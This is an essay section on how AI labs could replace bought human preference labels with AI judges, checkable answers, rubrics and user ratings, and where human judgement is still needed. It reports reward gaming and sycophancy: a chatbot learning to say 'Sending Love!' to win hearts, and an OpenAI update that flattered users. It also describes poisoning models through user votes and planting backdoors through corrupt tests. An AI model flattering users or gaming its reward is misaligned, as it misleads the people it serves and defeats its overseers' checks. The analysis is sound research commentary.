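If human labels are expensive, skewed and open to tampering, a lab might prefer to stop buying them. Whether it can do so matters for the main worry about data markets, the scarcity argument:

1. Alignment needs fresh human judgement.
2. Markets make that judgement dearer or narrower.
3. Nothing else can replace it.
4. So markets put alignment at risk.

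The second premise is about licences, access and wages, while the first and third are about how labs train models. If either the first or the third is false, the argument fails whatever happens to prices. If human labels became more expensive, a lab with a good enough substitute would buy fewer of them.

### How quickly preference data goes out of date

Old forum votes can still be used to train a reward model to recognise a clear proof. But as a lab improves its chatbot, older preference pairs end up comparing replies that the chatbot no longer writes.

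*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators kept comparing replies as the model changed. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on each batch of comparisons.

| Latest batch in the reward model's training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
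|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model did only somewhat better than guessing on comparisons newer than its training data. Its accuracy rose to between 72% and 74% after the team added the new batch to that data. The team had kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so changes to them probably explain little of why the model did worse on newer comparisons.

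This is good evidence for the first premise, at least for social chat. Training on the older judgements still helped with older batches, so those judgements were not wrong, but they didn't cover later ones. However, the annotators were judging which reply was more engaging, and what counts as engaging may change faster than what counts as correct or honest.

### Labels from AI judges

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early attempt to replace raters with a model. In the first stage, the model used written principles to criticise and revise its own replies, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. In the second, it wrote two replies to each prompt, a judge model chose the one that better followed a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices. The judge replaced people only for harmlessness labels, and people still provided the helpfulness labels.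 According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that AI feedback and human feedback produced about equally well-aligned models.

Labels from a model cost much less than labels from people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost 8.3 cents and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent. The gap is probably wider for preference pairs, where a person has to read two whole replies and a human label costs a dollar or more.

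The evidence on quality is mixed. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a benchmark of several labelling tasks in which models trained on AI labels consistently did worse than models trained on human ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found the opposite for preference pairs. They trained a very small model on people's labels for 30% of a dataset and had it label the other 70%. Then they trained a larger model on that 70%, once with people's labels and once with the small model's. The small model's labels worked better when each pair counted according to this weight:

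weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the small model gives to the reply it scores higher. A score gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91 and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10, so pairs with similar scores get little weight. On Anthropic's preference data, the method still won when people had labelled only 20% of the pairs, or about 34,000. At one to ten dollars each, these labels would cost $34,000 to $340,000, a fifth of the cost of labelling every pair by hand.

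A small model can outperform the people it learned from because it learns what their labels have in common and leaves out individual mistakes. It also leaves out dissenting judgements, but the experiment could not detect that loss because another reward model scored the results instead of a group of people. The models were also small, and each result came from a single training run.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) lists earlier findings that AI judges favour long replies, replies in a particular position, and replies from their own family of models. It also compares the qualities that models associate with popular answers with those that people on online platforms responded to. The two did not always match, and the models may have put too much weight on explicitly logical presentation. This doesn't prove that the models' taste was worse, since popularity is not the same as quality. For a lab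 that uses its own model as the judge, the bias towards the model's own family is the most serious, because each round of training may reinforce what the model already favours.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that using human labels to correct an AI judge's bias works better than mixing human and AI labels. Suppose people prefer the more heavily formatted reply 54% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 62% of the time. A lab that mixes 1,000 human labels with 100,000 AI labels gets 61.9%, almost the same as the judge alone. If the lab instead has the judge label the same 1,000 pairs as the people, it can measure the eight-point gap and subtract it from the judge's figure.

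The human labels limit how accurate the correction can be. If the AI judge and people disagree on about 27% of pairs, as OpenAI's raters did with each other, 1,000 human-labelled pairs leave a margin of error of about three points, however many AI labels the lab adds. The 1,000 human labels alone would estimate a single average just as well. AI labels are useful because they cover many more prompts and replies, but the judge may be biased differently on poems than on medicine, so the lab needs human labels on both.

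A lab can also send only the hard cases to people. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides items between a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts according to how uncertain the models are. This cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping errors below a set limit. The method assumes each item has a correct label, but many preference pairs don't have one.

Terms of service also limit which models a lab may use as judges. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and its *Business Terms* restrict this too. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid using its services to develop competing products, including by training AI models. A preference label is output, so a start-up that had ChatGPT label pairs for its own chatbot would probably break OpenAI's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic can use their own best models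 as judges, but a smaller lab has to find a model whose licence allows this use or pay people to do the judging.

### Answers that software can check

A lab needs no preference labels for a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes several solutions, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. For code, the program runs tests instead. Checking costs very little, and it works on problems too hard for most raters to judge.

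This is the clearest counterexample to the third premise, but a program can check only what someone has written a test for. Software could check the amount of rent owed and the length of the notice period in a landlord's letter, but not whether the tone was fair. Nie and colleagues similarly write that models built for useful tasks have objective tests and checkable rewards, while social chat has ambiguous and subjective goals.

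Tests leave gaps even in mathematics and code. A program can pass every test and still be impossible for a colleague to read, and correctness explained little about which answers people accepted on Stack Exchange's mathematics board. Tests can replace the people who label replies, but someone still has to decide what to test and supply the problems and tests. If these are corrupt, they can plant a backdoor in the model.

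### Criteria written once and applied many times

An AI judge can apply an expert's grading checklist to every reply the model produces during training, including replies that no ordinary program can mark.

Suppose a comparison takes five minutes and costs $1, and a set of criteria takes four hours and costs $400. A lab could buy 10,000 comparisons of replies to different prompts, or it could buy 100 sets of criteria and use each set to mark 1,000 replies.

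| | 10,000 comparisons | 100 sets of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work | 833 | 400 |
| Cost of human work | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Prompts covered | 10,000 | 100 |
| Judgements obtained | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Judgements per hour of human work | 12 | 250 |

The lab needs half as many hours, and each hour has about 20 times as much influence. The criteria also cover far fewer prompts, so the lab depends on the model to generalise from them. If an expert believes financial advice should always be cautious, that belief affects a thousand marks, with no second rater to outvote the expert.

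Criteria also cover only what their author can put into words, which leaves out much of what readers value in a story. A model marks the replies, so any bias in how it interprets the checklist affects every mark.

### Chats and ratings in exchange for access

Users of a free chatbot barter their chats and ratings for access to it, an arrangement that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call an "implicit data exchange". Because the ratings have no price, someone who rates replies carefully gets no more than someone who never rates any. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover its paid Claude Pro plan, so subscribers provide data as well as money unless they opt out.

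*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. The table gives the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for individual users. Google's terms are from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

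| Company | Ordinary chats | Feedback and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May be used for training unless the user opts out | OpenAI may use feedback without restriction or payment |
| Anthropic | May be used for training unless the user opts out | Anthropic still trains on chats that the user rates or that it flags for safety review |
| Google | Used for training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, feedback lets Google use it together with the last 24 hours of chats |

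At Anthropic and Google, a single thumbs-up can therefore bring a conversation into training even if the user had opted out. Business customers have different terms, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let them opt in to having their data used for training. If few do, labs will get little data this way from lawyers and engineers at work, whose judgement they otherwise buy at high rates.

Only a company with a very large audience can collect much of this data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The training set had a million examples, and a tenth of them had hearts. If those 100,000 examples were all different messages, the chatbot had to send about 100 million messages to collect them.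 A start-up whose chatbot sent 10,000 messages a day would take about 27 years to send that many.

### What users' ratings reward

Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot on three scores at once, for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. In a live test, giving the heart score a small weight raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and three times that weight raised them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the replies became more "positive and bubbly". When the team optimized too strongly for the heart score, the model began to end replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart as they said goodbye, and the model had apparently learned to say goodbye to get one. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

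OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

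This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 2 on the main reward and 0 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. If the thumbs-up score is added to the main reward with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins 2 to 1.6. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins 2.5 to 2.

OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person can enjoy praise for a business plan and regret the plan a year later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

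The episode doesn't show that ratings are worthless. OpenAI listed several changes that may have contributed to it, and still considered the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives another reason in its title. For example, a user knows whether a suggested repair fixed the boiler, while an AI judge or a hired rater does not. But people who aren't being flattered need to check the ratings.

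Ratings are also open to sabotage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a single user planted false facts in models with 7 billion parameters, using only prompts and a few hundred votes. However, the poisoned examples made up a tenth of a small training set.

Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, relied less on users' reactions, which they found noisy even after heavy filtering, and more on trained annotators' comparisons. They used only two predictions from user behaviour, whether someone would continue the chat and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to choose examples for training. Even so, users engaged less with one version of the chatbot that had a win rate above 70% according to a reward model trained on user traffic. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

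### Where the demand for human judgement has gone

The growth of companies that sell human judgement suggests that these substitutes have not made people unnecessary. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $2 billion in June 2026. (The $450 million figure given earlier is from October 2025.) Mercor now plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking clients among Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

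These figures probably overstate the growth in human work. They include the money that Mercor passes on to its experts, and Mercor may have taken business from rivals. Expert work also costs more per hour. In the example above, a lab that switched from comparisons to criteria would spend four times as much on half as many hours.

Much of the growth may have little to do with preferences. Contrary Research lists Mercor's products as human feedback, sample replies, model evaluation, grading criteria and practice environments for AI agents. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Foody also says that large companies outside the AI industry have begun buying the same services, and that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. He has an interest in saying so, but Mercor's revenue is consistent with his claims.

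Labs' accounts also suggest that demand has moved to different work. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it trained on sample replies "written by humans or existing models". It then rewarded replies for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Software can do much of the checking for correctness, but the other qualities depend on judgements by people or by models that imitate them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that the company was still paying people to choose between replies in 2026. Neither company says how much of its training depends on human labels.

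The third premise is therefore false for routine labelling, which AI judges can mostly take over, and for answers that software can check. It is closer to the truth for deciding what a good reply is and noticing when a substitute for human judgement has gone wrong. Afzali and colleagues' small model learned from people's labels, an AI judge's bias can be detected only by comparing its choices with people's, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its tests had missed.

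That work takes far fewer people than labelling every pair, and the leading labs can easily afford them. A shortage of human labels is therefore unlikely to stop those labs from aligning their models. Drawing those people from too narrow a group is a bigger danger, because substitutes for human labels apply their preferences to many more replies. If ten lawyers wrote the 100 sets of criteria in the example, each lawyer's taste would affect the marks of 10,000 replies.
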